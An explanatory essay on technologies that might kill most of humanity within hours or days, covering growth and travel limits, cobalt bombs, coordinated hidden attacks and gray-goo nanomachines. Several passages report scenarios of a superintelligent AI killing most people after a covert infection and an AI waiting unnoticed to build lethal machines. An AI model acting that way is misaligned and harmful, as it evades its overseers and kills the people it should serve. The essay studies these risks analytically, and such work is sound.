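# Technological catastrophes that could kill most of humanity within hours or days: how they might work, how fast they could spread, and what refuges could do

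## What it would mean for most of humanity to die within hours or days

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of people across the world, whether or not anyone survives. Most of those that researchers study, such as a pandemic, a famine after a nuclear war, or the long winter after an asteroid impact, would take months or years. In a smaller group of scenarios, a technology, or an AI system acting on its own, kills more than half of all people within hours or days. The proposed means include engineered disease, nuclear missiles, armed drones, machines that build copies of themselves from living matter, and attacks on power and data networks. No such event has happened, and specialists disagree about whether any of these means could cause one.

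A little over eight billion people are alive today, so "most" means more than four billion. About 170,000 people die on an ordinary day. Four billion deaths in one day would be more than twenty thousand times that number, or about 46,000 a second. Spread over a week, the rate would still be about 6,600 a second. Killing everyone in the world's hundred largest cities would fall far short of four billion deaths, so the catastrophe would also have to reach small towns and much of the countryside.

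These figures count direct deaths, which the agent or weapon itself causes through infection, blast or radiation. Indirect deaths come later, from hunger, cold, untreated illness or disorder. If an attack killed a tenth of humanity in an afternoon and famine killed half over the following two years, most of humanity would die, but not within hours or days. The difference matters for preparation because a sealed room may help against an airborne infection but not against a failed harvest.

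### Extinction, collapse and slow catastrophes

Extinction is the death of every human being, and a catastrophe that kills most people, however quickly, can fall far short of it. If 99 percent of people died, about eighty million would remain, roughly the population of Germany. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg point out in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* that people are scattered over the planet, that some go months without outside contact, and that some have several years of stored food. They argue that to kill everyone directly, a danger must be everywhere people could be (such as a toxin throughout the atmosphere), travel with people wherever they go, or involve someone deliberately hunting down survivors.

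Writers on AI sometimes don't distinguish between killing almost everyone and killing everyone. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) use "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent both, but it is less useful for thinking about refuges, whose whole purpose is to stop a catastrophe that kills almost everyone from killing everyone. Refuges are isolated, supplied places meant to keep a group alive through a global catastrophe so that it can rebuild.

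The collapse of institutions is also distinct from mass death. The Soviet state dissolved in 1991 without mass killing. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, but kingdoms and the Church survived. Collapse could still follow from a fast catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors consider a case in which enough death and destruction ends civilisation but not the species, and a later disaster wipes out a weakened humanity, possibly after hundreds or thousands of years. They call the likelihood of such a permanent loss an open question.

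Slow catastrophes can begin abruptly, which makes them easy to confuse with fast ones. An asteroid strikes in seconds, but on the usual account most of its victims later starve because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need. A species could die out even more slowly through falling births, without anyone being killed. Critch and Tsimerman leave that possibility aside partly because it is less abrupt.

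### Four stages

Any such event can be divided into four stages. In the hidden phase, a harmful agent grows or spreads before anyone recognises it. A trigger, such as an order to launch, a signal or the end of an incubation period, then turns its presence into harm. The killing phase runs from the first mass deaths to the death of most of those who will die directly. The aftermath includes the indirect deaths and whatever rebuilding the survivors manage. Warning time is measured separately, from when the danger is recognised to when it reaches a given person or place. It can vary within one event, from none in a capital city to a month on an island.

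Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide the process into origin, scaling and endgame because they want to know where people could intervene. Two of their observations still fit the four stages closely. A response can fail because people don't recognise the danger while it grows, as with a disease that has a long incubation period, or because the danger moves too fast once it becomes apparent. The first case corresponds to a long hidden phase and the second to a short killing phase, and a single event could have both.

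When someone describes humanity dying "within hours", the hours usually belong to the killing phase alone. A little notation makes the reason plain. Let E be the moment at which a given person is exposed to the agent and D the delay before it kills them. That person dies at

T = E + D

and the length of the killing phase is the spread of T across everyone who dies. A small D, meaning an agent that kills each victim quickly, does not make the killing phase short if the exposures straggle over years.

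The great epidemics show this. Plague killed many of its victims within a week of the first symptoms, and its pneumonic form could kill in two or three days. Yet the Black Death reached Sicily in 1347, England in 1348, Scandinavia in 1349 and Moscow only in the early 1350s. D was a matter of days, but the killing phase lasted about five years because the disease had to travel. By 1918 diseases could travel by steamship and troop train. That year's influenza killed some patients within a day or two of falling ill, and the autumn wave, which caused most of the deaths, was largely over in about four months. A common estimate of the whole pandemic's toll is 50 million, which is under three percent of a world population of about 1.8 billion. Other estimates range from 17 million to 100 million.

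Mass death within hours happens on a smaller scale. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed about 230,000 people in more than a dozen countries, nearly all in a single day, because one wave reached all the exposed coasts within a few hours. That was about one in every 28,000 people alive at the time.

So the killing phase could be short for the whole world in two ways. E could be almost the same for everybody, which is roughly what a very large missile attack would be meant to achieve. Or E could vary by weeks or months while nothing seems to be wrong, with the harm then beginning everywhere together. The second way doesn't save any time overall, because the agent still has to reach billions of people during the hidden phase, when somebody might notice it.

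### How the idea developed

The modern version dates from a radio programme in February 1950, weeks after President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. Four scientists discussed the weapon on the University of Chicago Round Table, and the university published the transcript as *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950). Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the American atomic project, said that someone could deliberately design hydrogen bombs to produce a long-lived radioactive element. He imagined an element that would last about five years, drift through the air and settle as dust over the whole earth. He calculated that about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would be enough to kill everyone. The idea soon became known as the cobalt bomb, after an element whose radioactive form has a half-life of just over five years.

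Szilard thought a country losing a war might want such a weapon because it could threaten to use it, and he doubted that its enemy would dare to treat the threat as a bluff. He also agreed with Harrison Brown, the chemist who led the discussion, that killing everyone this way would be easier than killing only some people, because nobody knew how to make the wind carry the dust to only one country.

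Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported that other physicists were unimpressed, complaining that no one knew accurately how much continued radiation it takes to kill a person, or how hydrogen bombs would work. James Arnold of the University of Chicago gave a more careful reply. According to the newspaper report *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*, he thought a cobalt device might come close to killing everyone, but doubted that it would kill every last person. He estimated that it would cost at least $4 billion to $40 billion and take five or ten years of work. The Harvard Crimson's *Science Column* (1950) adds that he expected some areas to stay relatively uncontaminated, and complains that a debate about the end of the human race had appeared in the science news as a question of cost and mechanics.

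Neither side claimed that the deaths would come quickly. In Szilard's scenario, the dust settles over years. It would kill nearly everyone, but so slowly that people with a well-supplied shelter would at least have time to get inside.

Ten years later, in *On Thermonuclear War*, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, asked readers to imagine a $10 billion device, perhaps thousands of feet underground, whose only function is to destroy all human life. Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) reprints the passage. A computer connected to sensors across the United States would quickly set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. A more ambitious model would enforce a published list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union. Kahn noted that the Soviets would rush to build their own, and that the first paragraph of each list would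 probably forbid the other side's machine.

Kahn offered all this as a caricature of existing strategy, and he rejected the device because no one could control it well enough: a failure would kill too many people, and too automatically. His former colleague Daniel Ellsberg, in an account carried by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, recalled that Kahn thought the machine could be ready within ten years and fairly cheaply, and that Stanley Kubrick took the concept from Kahn for the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. Kahn's computer would remove the minutes or hours in which a person might decide otherwise, but it would not change how long the victims take to die. Even in the film, the Soviet ambassador says the fallout would take ten months to kill its victims.

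In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* that replicators, machines that copy themselves using materials around them, might "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Robert Freitas later quoted this line in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*. In 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised a broader concern in a *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and the resources of a state, whereas genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might let small groups release something that copies itself.

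In the AI scenarios of the 2020s, the killer is often a superintelligent AI, a hypothetical system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. The scenarios differ a lot in how fast people die. In two of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, most people die over months or a few years. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, most die within hours, after an infection has spread unnoticed.

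### What has to go wrong

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) proposes breaking every global catastrophe scenario into the same three components: a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or mitigate the damage. In the paper's asteroid example, humanity cannot deflect the asteroid, dust spreads around the globe, and the loss of sunlight undermines the food system.

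One classification defines a critical system as any system or process whose disturbance, past a certain limit, could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These systems range from the physical conditions for life, through cells and organs, to ecosystems, food supply, health care and utilities. The lower levels keep individual bodies alive, and the higher ones keep the population at its present size. The classification does not include time, but failures at the lower levels can kill faster. People last minutes without air, days without water and weeks without food, so even a sudden collapse of the food supply could not kill most of humanity within hours. The system that fails would have to be the human body, or something the body needs from minute to minute.

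A catastrophe can spread globally through an object so massive that it affects the whole planet, through winds and ocean currents, or through human networks. Avin and colleagues pay particular attention to combinations of these mechanisms, such as a germ that replicates biologically and is carried through airports much further than it could spread alone. A computer worm can spread at the speed of digital communication and shut down power plants, but any resulting deaths would come more slowly, as people succumbed to thirst, cold or lack of medicine.

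Prevention and mitigation can fail because of individuals, institutions or relations between states. A pathogen may escape from a laboratory because of one careless worker, too few staff, or weak international monitoring, and each cause needs a different remedy. Avin and his co-authors cite the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident as a smaller disaster with the same kind of causes, since the authorities supervising Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. Ordinary disaster policy relies on recovery and compensation, which they consider inadequate for threats with "limited reaction time and no second chance".

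How much a lack of reaction time matters depends on what else stands in the way. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg write the probability p that a given risk causes extinction as a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Speed mostly affects g. If events move too fast for any response to work, g approaches 1. For such cases, with a large asteroid as its example, the paper recommends spending on prevention and survival rather than on futile reactions. Raising g from one half to nearly 1 nearly doubles p, the probability of extinction, and halving e would cancel the increase. Refuges are meant to lower e. Protection that people install in homes and workplaces beforehand could still lower g, since it works without anyone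 having to react.

For each proposed mechanism, then, we need to find out what determines the speed of both its hidden phase and its killing phase, and how much preparation could help people who may get no warning.

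## What limits how fast a danger can cross the world

Growth, travel and coordination limit any fast catastrophe, whatever technology it uses. A danger that starts in one laboratory, factory or computer has to multiply until there is enough of it to kill billions of people, and it has to reach them. An attacker who puts the means of killing in place everywhere beforehand avoids both delays on the day of the attack, but has to keep the preparations secret until then.

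### Growth

Suppose the number of infected people, infected computers or replicators starts at one and doubles at a steady pace. Ten doublings give about a thousand, twenty about a million and thirty about a billion. Reaching one for each of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive takes 33 doublings, since log₂(8.2 billion) ≈ 32.9. The total time is therefore 33 times the doubling time.

| Doubling time | From 1 to 8.2 billion (33 doublings) | From the first 1,000 (23 doublings) | From the first 8 million (10 doublings) |
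|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 55 minutes | 38 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 1 hour | 33 hours | 23 hours | 10 hours |
| 3 days | 99 days | 69 days | 30 days |

Reported covid cases doubled roughly every three days in many countries in March 2020. Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000) estimates that the smallest machine that could feed on living matter would need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. Nobody has built such a machine. The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes, so 33 doublings would take them 8 to 11 hours, but they can digest only certain foods and need the right temperature and acidity.

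The right-hand column matters most for warning. By the time the count reaches eight million, which is only one person in a thousand, 23 of the 33 doublings are over.

But one machine per person may be far too few to hurt anybody. 8.2 billion of Freitas's smallest machines would weigh about 14 micrograms, roughly as much as a fine grain of sand. Freitas also calculates how long one machine would take to turn the world's living matter into copies of itself, which requires multiplying its mass nearly 10³³ times, or about 109 doublings. He gets 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours, by assuming that each part of a new machine starts work as soon as it is finished. If a copy must be complete before it can begin copying, which he considers more practical, it takes about three hours. At these rates, needing vastly more machines adds only a couple of hours, provided the pace holds.

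It usually doesn't hold. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, list what steady exponential growth requires: plenty of materials, energy and information, somewhere for the waste to go, room to move, and not too many losses. Ecologists often describe the slowdown with the logistic equation,

dN/dt = R N (1 − N/K)

where N is the current number, R the growth rate when nothing is in short supply, and K the largest number that the surroundings can support. While N is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As N approaches K, new copies find less and less left to use, and the curve flattens into an S.

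If K is 8.2 billion people, the danger reaches half of them after 33 doubling times, 90 percent after 36 and 99 percent after about 40. Reaching all but the last person takes 66, so the second half of humanity takes as long as the first. The equation assumes that everyone mixes evenly, so even these times are too short for islands or for people who stay at home.

The growth rate R is the rate at which machines are built minus the rate at which they are lost. If defenders destroy one machine for every two built, R halves and every time in the table doubles.

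Crowding slows growth far more when the copies can't move. Freitas and Merkle cite a calculation by Taneja and Walsh for square machines that stay where their parents built them on a flat surface. Their number doubles only four times. After that, only machines at the edge have a free side where they can build a copy, and the population after n generations is 2n² − 6n + 8. Reaching 8.2 billion machines then takes about 64,000 generations, compared with 33 if doubling continued. At 100 seconds per generation, that is 74 days instead of 55 minutes. Starting in many well-separated places postpones the slowdown, because each group has its own free edge.

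### Travel

Even a population that multiplied instantly would have to cover the ground. For replicators spreading outward over the earth's surface, Freitas approximates the minimum time as

t ≥ (1/v) × √(4πR² / N)

Here v is how fast they spread, R is now the radius of the earth (6,370 km) and N is the number of places they start from. The area of the globe is 4πR², about 510 million square kilometres. Dividing it by N gives the area that each starting group has to cover, and taking the square root converts this to a distance.

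Freitas sets the speed, v, at 10 metres a second, roughly the average wind speed, because machines that small would mostly drift. Starting from one point, they would have to travel about 22,600 km, which would take 26 days. If they started from 10,000 evenly spaced points, each group would only have to cross a patch about 226 km wide, which would take about 6 hours.

He calls the approximation crude, and it somewhat overstates the minimum time. The farthest apart two points on earth can be is about 20,000 km, which takes 23 days at the same speed, and a machine in the middle of a 226 km patch could reach the corners in between four and five hours. The square root matters much more than this error, because an attacker needs four times as many starting points to halve the time. Cutting it from six hours to one takes about 390,000 starting points.

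Freitas concludes that if the machines start from enough places, travel time alone doesn't rule out the destruction of the biosphere in about 1,000 seconds, though heat and the supply of sunlight set separate limits. But that figure assumes the machines are already in position. He imagines fast aircraft scattering them around the world, and the flights would take hours or days, on top of the time needed to make and load the machines.

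Growth and travel can overlap, so the slower of the two sets the minimum total time. Replicators that start in one place and double every hour need only 33 hours to multiply but 26 days to spread.

Real winds carry material at different speeds in different directions. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, the CTBTO, an international body that runs a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests, tracked radioactive traces to the west coast of the United States within five days of the earthquake. They had travelled some 8,000 km at an average of nearly 20 metres a second, about twice Freitas's figure. By day 15, stations could detect them across the northern hemisphere. But they stayed north of the equator for the first four weeks, and by 13 April stations in Australia and Fiji had detected them too.

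Those traces were far too weak to harm anyone outside Japan. A poison would have to arrive in a lethal amount, which would take much longer if it depended on the air mixing thoroughly. Air takes two to six months to mix within a hemisphere and about a year to mix between hemispheres, according to a lecture at the University of Mainz (2019). Holzer (1999) found in a computer model that exchange between the hemispheres takes about seven months. In *Evaluating Simulations of Interhemispheric Transport*, Yang, Waugh and colleagues (2019) calculated about 1.4 years from surface measurements of an industrial gas that comes mostly from the north. They warn that this is an overestimate, partly because the gas's concentration differs more between the hemispheres at the surface than higher up. Models that include the whole lower atmosphere give about half as long, which would bring the result close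 to Holzer's.

Nearly nine in ten people live north of the equator, so a poison released there could kill most of humanity without crossing it. The slow exchange of air between the hemispheres matters more for whether anyone survives than for whether most people die.

| What travels | Journey | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio or network signal | Halfway round the world, 20,000 km | About 0.1 second | Speed of light in optical fibre |
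| Long-range missile | Between continents, 10,000 km | About half an hour | Typical flight |
| Airliner | Halfway round the world, 20,000 km | About 22 hours, plus a stop for fuel | 900 km an hour |
| Winds within a hemisphere | First traces throughout | About 2 weeks | CTBTO |
| Winds within a hemisphere | Thorough mixing | 2 to 6 months | University of Mainz |
| Air between hemispheres | First traces | 4 to 5 weeks | CTBTO |
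| Air between hemispheres | Exchange | 7 months to 1.4 years | Holzer; Yang and colleagues |

The slowest of these takes hundreds of millions of times as long as the fastest. But a signal delivers only an instruction, so it can kill only through something already at its destination. A missile carries its own weapon, which someone must have built and aimed in advance. Airliners can carry an infected passenger or cargo to any large city within about a day, though reaching most villages takes a further trip by road.

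### Acting everywhere at once

If the means of killing are already in place wherever people live, a signal or a clock can set them all off within a second. They then have to multiply and spread earlier, during the hidden phase.

In June 2025 Ukraine used drones to attack Russian air bases thousands of miles from the front and from one another. According to Axios' *How Ukraine's "Spiderweb" ensnared Russia* (2025), President Zelensky said that the operation took a year, six months and nine days from the start of planning, and that operatives worked inside Russia for months without being caught. Ukraine's security service claimed hits on 41 aircraft, which Moscow didn't confirm. Janes' *Activity analysis* reports that the strike on one of the five targets failed because munitions exploded on the way, so about eighteen months of preparation led to surprise attacks at four places on one day.

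In September 2024, Israel attacked the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah using pagers that its members were already carrying. The first reports counted at least nine dead and 2,800 wounded, about one death per 300 injuries, so striking many people at once did not make the attack especially lethal. A former Israeli official said in Axios' *Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation* (2024) that Israel had planned to save the pagers for the opening of an all-out war. US officials told Axios that Israel acted early because it feared discovery, and one of them called it "a use it or lose it moment". The Jerusalem Post (2024) disputed this, reporting that whoever was responsible chose the timing carefully and was not reacting to a sudden discovery by Hezbollah.

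Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model the same choice for someone who knows of a secret weakness in an enemy's computers. Waiting may bring a moment when more is at stake, but it also gives the enemy time to find and repair the weakness. The less likely the weakness is to remain usable, the stronger the case for using it now, even for a small gain.

For a worldwide attack, that chance would depend heavily on the number of hidden sites. Suppose that people have the same small probability q of discovering each site in any month, independently of the others. The probability that all N sites stay hidden for m months is

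(1 − q)^(N × m)

With five sites, 18 months and a q of one percent, the chance that every site stays hidden is about 40 percent. With 10,000 sites and the same q, the chance that all of them stay hidden for even the first month is practically zero. For even odds of keeping 10,000 sites hidden for 18 months, q would have to be about one in 260,000. Using a hundred times as many starting points would cut Freitas's travel time to a tenth, but would also give people a hundred times as many sites to find.

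The calculation assumes that any single discovery would end the plan, which may be too optimistic. Whoever made the discovery might not understand it or might fail to convince anyone else. Something microscopic could also be much harder to notice than a drone.

Freitas describes an attack in which replicators first multiply secretly, then stop copying themselves and turn to destruction. He thinks defenders have their best chance while the replicators are still multiplying, because they then have three advantages. They can have large numbers of their own machines waiting, they can concentrate on fighting while the replicators must also copy themselves, and disabling a complex machine usually takes fewer resources than building one. Once the destruction begins, only the first advantage remains fully effective. All this assumes that both sides have equally good technology, and defenders would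 need extensive surveillance to notice the replicators in time.

Discovery can also bring the attack forward, because an attacker who realises that someone has found part of the arrangement may set off the rest at once, as the US officials say Israel did. The attack would then be smaller than planned, but its victims might have no more warning. If the number of people an agent had reached kept doubling, and the attacker triggered it three doublings before it reached all 8.2 billion, it would already have reached about one billion.

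## Self-replicating machines that consume living matter

In theory, replicators multiply faster than anything else that might kill most of humanity. Drexler raised the danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986) as a warning about a technology he wanted people to develop. He expected engineers to build assemblers, machines small enough to put objects together molecule by molecule, which would then build more assemblers. Some might escape and survive outdoors. He wrote that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants, and that tough "bacteria" able to eat anything could spread on the wind like pollen.

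People interested in nanotechnology, the engineering of structures a few millionths of a millimetre across, came to call this the gray goo problem. Drexler said that the machines need not be gray or gooey, and that the name was a reminder that something able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than crabgrass. He thought a laboratory accident could start such a catastrophe. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015) includes gray goo among four ways a civilisation might destroy itself and leave traces for telescopes to find.

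Freitas, who worked at the nanotechnology company Zyvex in 2000, made a first attempt to calculate how fast self-replicating machines could consume living matter. He doubted that anyone would create such machines by accident. He thought a machine that could digest every kind of living matter would be so hard to design that it would appear only after a long, deliberate effort.

### Two hours on paper

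Freitas's ideal case, which takes a little over two hours, spreads the machines evenly through all living matter and ignores heat. He estimates that the simplest self-sufficient machine would need about 70 million atoms, including two mechanical arms and a small computer. Drexler had designed an arm that could put about a million molecules in place every second, which is where the minimum copying time of 100 seconds comes from. If the machines' total mass grows continuously, the time they need is

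t = τ × ln(M / M₀)

where τ is the copying time, M₀ the mass of the first machine (1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg) and M the mass of all the machines at the end. The machines consist largely of carbon, and carbon makes up about 23 percent of living matter, so Freitas sets M at 23 percent of the mass of the biosphere, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. The logarithm comes to about 76, hence the 7,600 seconds. Faster arms might copy a machine in one second and finish in 76, but he thinks the extra heat and the errors it causes probably rule that out.

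The mass of the biosphere has little effect on the time required. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that living things contain 550 billion tonnes of carbon, half of what Freitas had assumed. Halving M subtracts ln 2 from the logarithm, which shortens the time by about 70 seconds. Even if the biosphere were a thousand times smaller, the machines would take an hour and 55 minutes.

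Scarce ingredients could matter much more. The designs available in 2000 were 4 to 8 percent sulphur by weight, but the human body is only 0.2 percent sulphur. A machine that had to wait for enough sulphur might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself, or three and a half days instead of two hours. Better designs could avoid some of these shortages.

Energy would be less of a problem at first. The average square metre of land carries about 10 kg of living matter, from which the machines could extract roughly as much energy as ten days of bright sunshine would provide. But diamond stores several times more energy than the same volume of wood or protein, so machines made of diamond-like material might run out of energy before they had used all the carbon. The matter they left unused would still be dead.

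### Waste heat

The two-hour version fails because it would overheat the machines' food. Freitas calculates that burning the whole biosphere would release about 10²³ joules. That heat would warm the oceans and the ground by about a hundredth of a degree if it spread evenly through them, but the machines would be touching what they ate, under a layer of still air that conducts heat badly. If the heat stayed with the machines and their food, both would warm by about 5,000°C, and water would boil and wood would catch fire long before they got that hot.

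So the machines have to slow down, and Freitas asks by how much. He looks at the last doubling, when they go from half the biosphere to all of it, and balances the heat they produce against the heat that the planet can radiate into space:

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

E is the heat from the last doubling, R is the radius of the earth, T is the average surface temperature in kelvin, and P is the power of the sunlight the surface absorbs. The constants ε and σ describe how well a warm surface radiates. Because T is raised to the fourth power, a slightly hotter planet loses heat much faster, so the machines can work faster.

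The outcome then depends on how much heat the machines give off for each kilogram of new machine they build. Drexler estimated about 100 million joules (100 MJ) for designs not optimized to save energy, and thought 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory. Nobody has a design that could come near the lower figure.

| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
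|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27°C) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (100°C) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas's main result is the 20 months at 285 K in the first row. His model leaves out the greenhouse effect and so starts from a cooler earth than the real one, which makes 285 K equivalent to about 4°C of warming. He also gives a figure of about 7 months at 300 K, but that covers all the doublings that are limited by heat, while the 20 months covers only the last. Each heat-limited doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so together they take about twice as long as the last. Counted in the same way as the 7 months, conversion at 285 K would take more than three years.

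At 300 K, machines that copy themselves in 100 seconds would reach the heat limit in under two hours. They would then weigh about 50 million tonnes, a hundred-thousandth of the biosphere's mass. The remaining 17 or so doublings would take 7 months.

These times are probably too long, judging by Freitas's own numbers. Drexler's 100 MJ is the heat for each kilogram of finished machine, but Freitas multiplies it by the mass of the entire biosphere, which gives 5 × 10²³ joules. That is five times the energy he expects from burning everything alive. He calculates that there is only enough carbon for machines weighing 23 percent as much as the biosphere, and the last doubling builds only half of those. These two limits reduce the heat to about 6 × 10²² joules and every time in the table to about a ninth, so the 7 months become about 27 days. Using Bar-On's lower estimate of living matter, which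 made almost no difference to the ideal case, halves this to about 13 days.

The heat limit is also a better guide to how fast the machines could consume forests than to how fast they could kill people. Humans contain about a ten-thousandth of the carbon in living things, so most people could die while nearly all of the biosphere was still intact. By the time heat began to slow the machines at 300 K, there would already be about six kilograms of them per person.

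### Machines in the air

Freitas also considers machines that float in the air, take their materials from it and run on sunlight. They would harm life by blocking the sun. He estimates that the smallest practical machine would copy itself in about 46 minutes. A swarm that began with one machine would block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days and essentially all of it after 2.0 days, ignoring the weeks the machines might take to drift around the world.

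Instruments in 2000 could already detect a change of about 1 percent in sunlight, which would give about three and a half hours of warning. Better dust monitors might detect the swarm at a hundred-millionth of its full size, but it grows so fast that this would still give only about 14 hours.

After that the machines shade one another, and growth is no longer exponential because the available sunlight limits it. Freitas calculates that the swarm would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air, which he thinks would give defenders time to catch up. They would drop other machines, which also don't exist, from a million sites around the world and use the fine nets they carry to sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day.

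Even if the sky went black over an afternoon, the darkness would kill people over months rather than hours, through cold and hunger, much as it would after an asteroid strike. Anyone with enough stored food and fuel could hope to outlast the dark if the defenders eventually cleared it.

### Hidden growth and detection

A population of machines could also grow large before attacking. Freitas imagines one growing on the seabed and then moving onto land. Methane and dissolved carbon dioxide in the seabed environment hold more than ten times as much carbon as all living things. He thinks people could detect the population's heat once it reached about 20,000 tonnes. Machines that built themselves out of rock would have to run on sunlight and would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of the biosphere.

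In a deliberate two-stage attack, the length of the killing phase would depend on how many machines had already accumulated and how near they were to people, rather than on how fast they copied themselves. It could be short. The months that Freitas calculates would apply only to the hidden phase, if at all, since the attacker wouldn't need to convert the whole biosphere.

Defence therefore depends heavily on detection, and Freitas is optimistic about it. He recommends watching the earth's surface continuously with infrared satellites, banning experiments with machines that forage and copy themselves, and starting long-term research on defences. He also proposes eventually using about 10²¹ microscopic monitors to visit every plant and animal cell on earth once a year. Together they would take up about 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large power stations.

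Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, read the paper within days and welcomed the numbers but not the conclusion. In a mailing-list post, *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) ridiculed the 20-month scenario because it relies on the machines staying below the threshold of climate monitoring while they consume the biosphere. People would notice the destruction of New York even if climate monitoring detected no warming. If the machines would be noticed anyway, replicating slowly gives them no advantage.

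He also thought the machines would need far less than 100 MJ/kg. Freitas himself estimates that plants use about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix. At 10 MJ/kg, the 7 months would shrink to about three weeks, or to less than three days if the smaller heat total is also right.

Finney also objected that Freitas treats detecting the machines as the hard part and stopping them as comparatively easy, when most people who had thought about it believed the opposite. He argued that a system able to inspect every cell on the planet would be among the most advanced imaginable uses of nanotechnology, yet Freitas pits it against attackers less efficient than grass. If replicators come first, they could destroy the world long before anyone finishes the defence. This is the hardest of Finney's objections to answer, because Freitas's case for defence assumes equally good technology on both sides,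 and the two sides may not get it at the same time.

Michael Lorrey (2000) replied the next day that crowding would slow the machines too, because each generation would have to travel farther to find food before it could start copying.

### Could such machines exist?

Finney and Freitas were arguing about what replicators would do, but the chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody could build the assemblers that replicators depend on. Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, gave two reasons in *Scientific American* in 2001. The first, which he called the problem of fat fingers, was that an assembler would have to control every atom around a chemical reaction to control the reaction itself, and there isn't room for that many fingers when the fingers are also made of atoms. The second, sticky fingers, was that an atom that bonds to a finger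 may not detach in the right place.

Drexler objected that he had never proposed such fingers. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, he pointed to ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins by bringing the right molecules together. Smalley replied that ribosomes and enzymes need water, which limits what they can make, and that pushing two molecules together wouldn't make them react as intended. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and would use rigid machinery to hold reactive molecules in position. Smalley didn't believe this would control the chemistry, and ended by accusing Drexler and his followers of frightening children.

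Cells show that molecular machines can build copies of themselves, so Smalley could not rule out replicators in general. His case was much stronger against the kind that Freitas considers, which would be dry, rigid and able to consume anything. Drexler could reply with calculations but had no working example.

In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that useful nanotechnology doesn't need free-living replicators. A factory could contain vast numbers of tiny machines fixed in place, working on purified chemicals and following instructions from outside. It might make the parts for another factory, but it couldn't move around or feed on living things. Building a replicator that could live in the wild would take a lot of extra work and bring its makers little benefit, so they recommended banning such machines and worrying more about new weapons.

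Using fixed factories makes Drexler's original accident much less likely, because they have none of the equipment needed to operate outdoors. It does less to prevent a deliberate catastrophe, because work on these factories would still teach people how to position molecules, store instructions and manage heat, which anyone building a replicator would need to know.

### From diamond to silicon

Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle set up a research programme, the Nanofactory Collaboration, to build such a factory from diamond and similar materials. They hoped to assemble complicated structures in large numbers by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030, but most of the work that followed was calculation.

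One simulation tested a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In four runs out of five, the pair stayed on the tool as it pulled away, which is almost exactly Smalley's sticky-finger problem. In a later, more elaborate simulation, the same tool worked every time. The calculations also showed that tools could bond to each other if they touched, which would be a serious problem for a factory that needed huge numbers of them close together.

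The only experimental team in the collaboration, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. The researchers couldn't get reliable images of individual atoms on its surface, so they couldn't tell whether they had put anything in the right place. They switched to silicon and flipped pairs of atoms back and forth by mechanical force. The collaboration seems to have stopped by the early 2010s.

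A computational physicist reviewed this work in 2023 because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had used diamond-like microscopic machines as an example of how an AI could kill everyone. The physicist guessed that, at the pace of research at the time, Drexler-style factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible.

Several readers replied that the pace of human research is a poor guide to what a superintelligent AI could do. The review had considered faster research, but mainly over the next decade and assuming no sudden leap in AI. It argued that someone still has to order parts, prepare samples and work out why an experiment failed, and that accurate simulations can take weeks even on supercomputers. One reader thought an AI might be willing to wait months or even years if nobody noticed.

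Another pointed out that Drexler had deliberately chosen diamond as a difficult test, so the failure to build with it doesn't show that every molecular factory would fail. That seems fair, though a builder who gives up diamond also gives up much of the strength and stiffness that made the original designs attractive.

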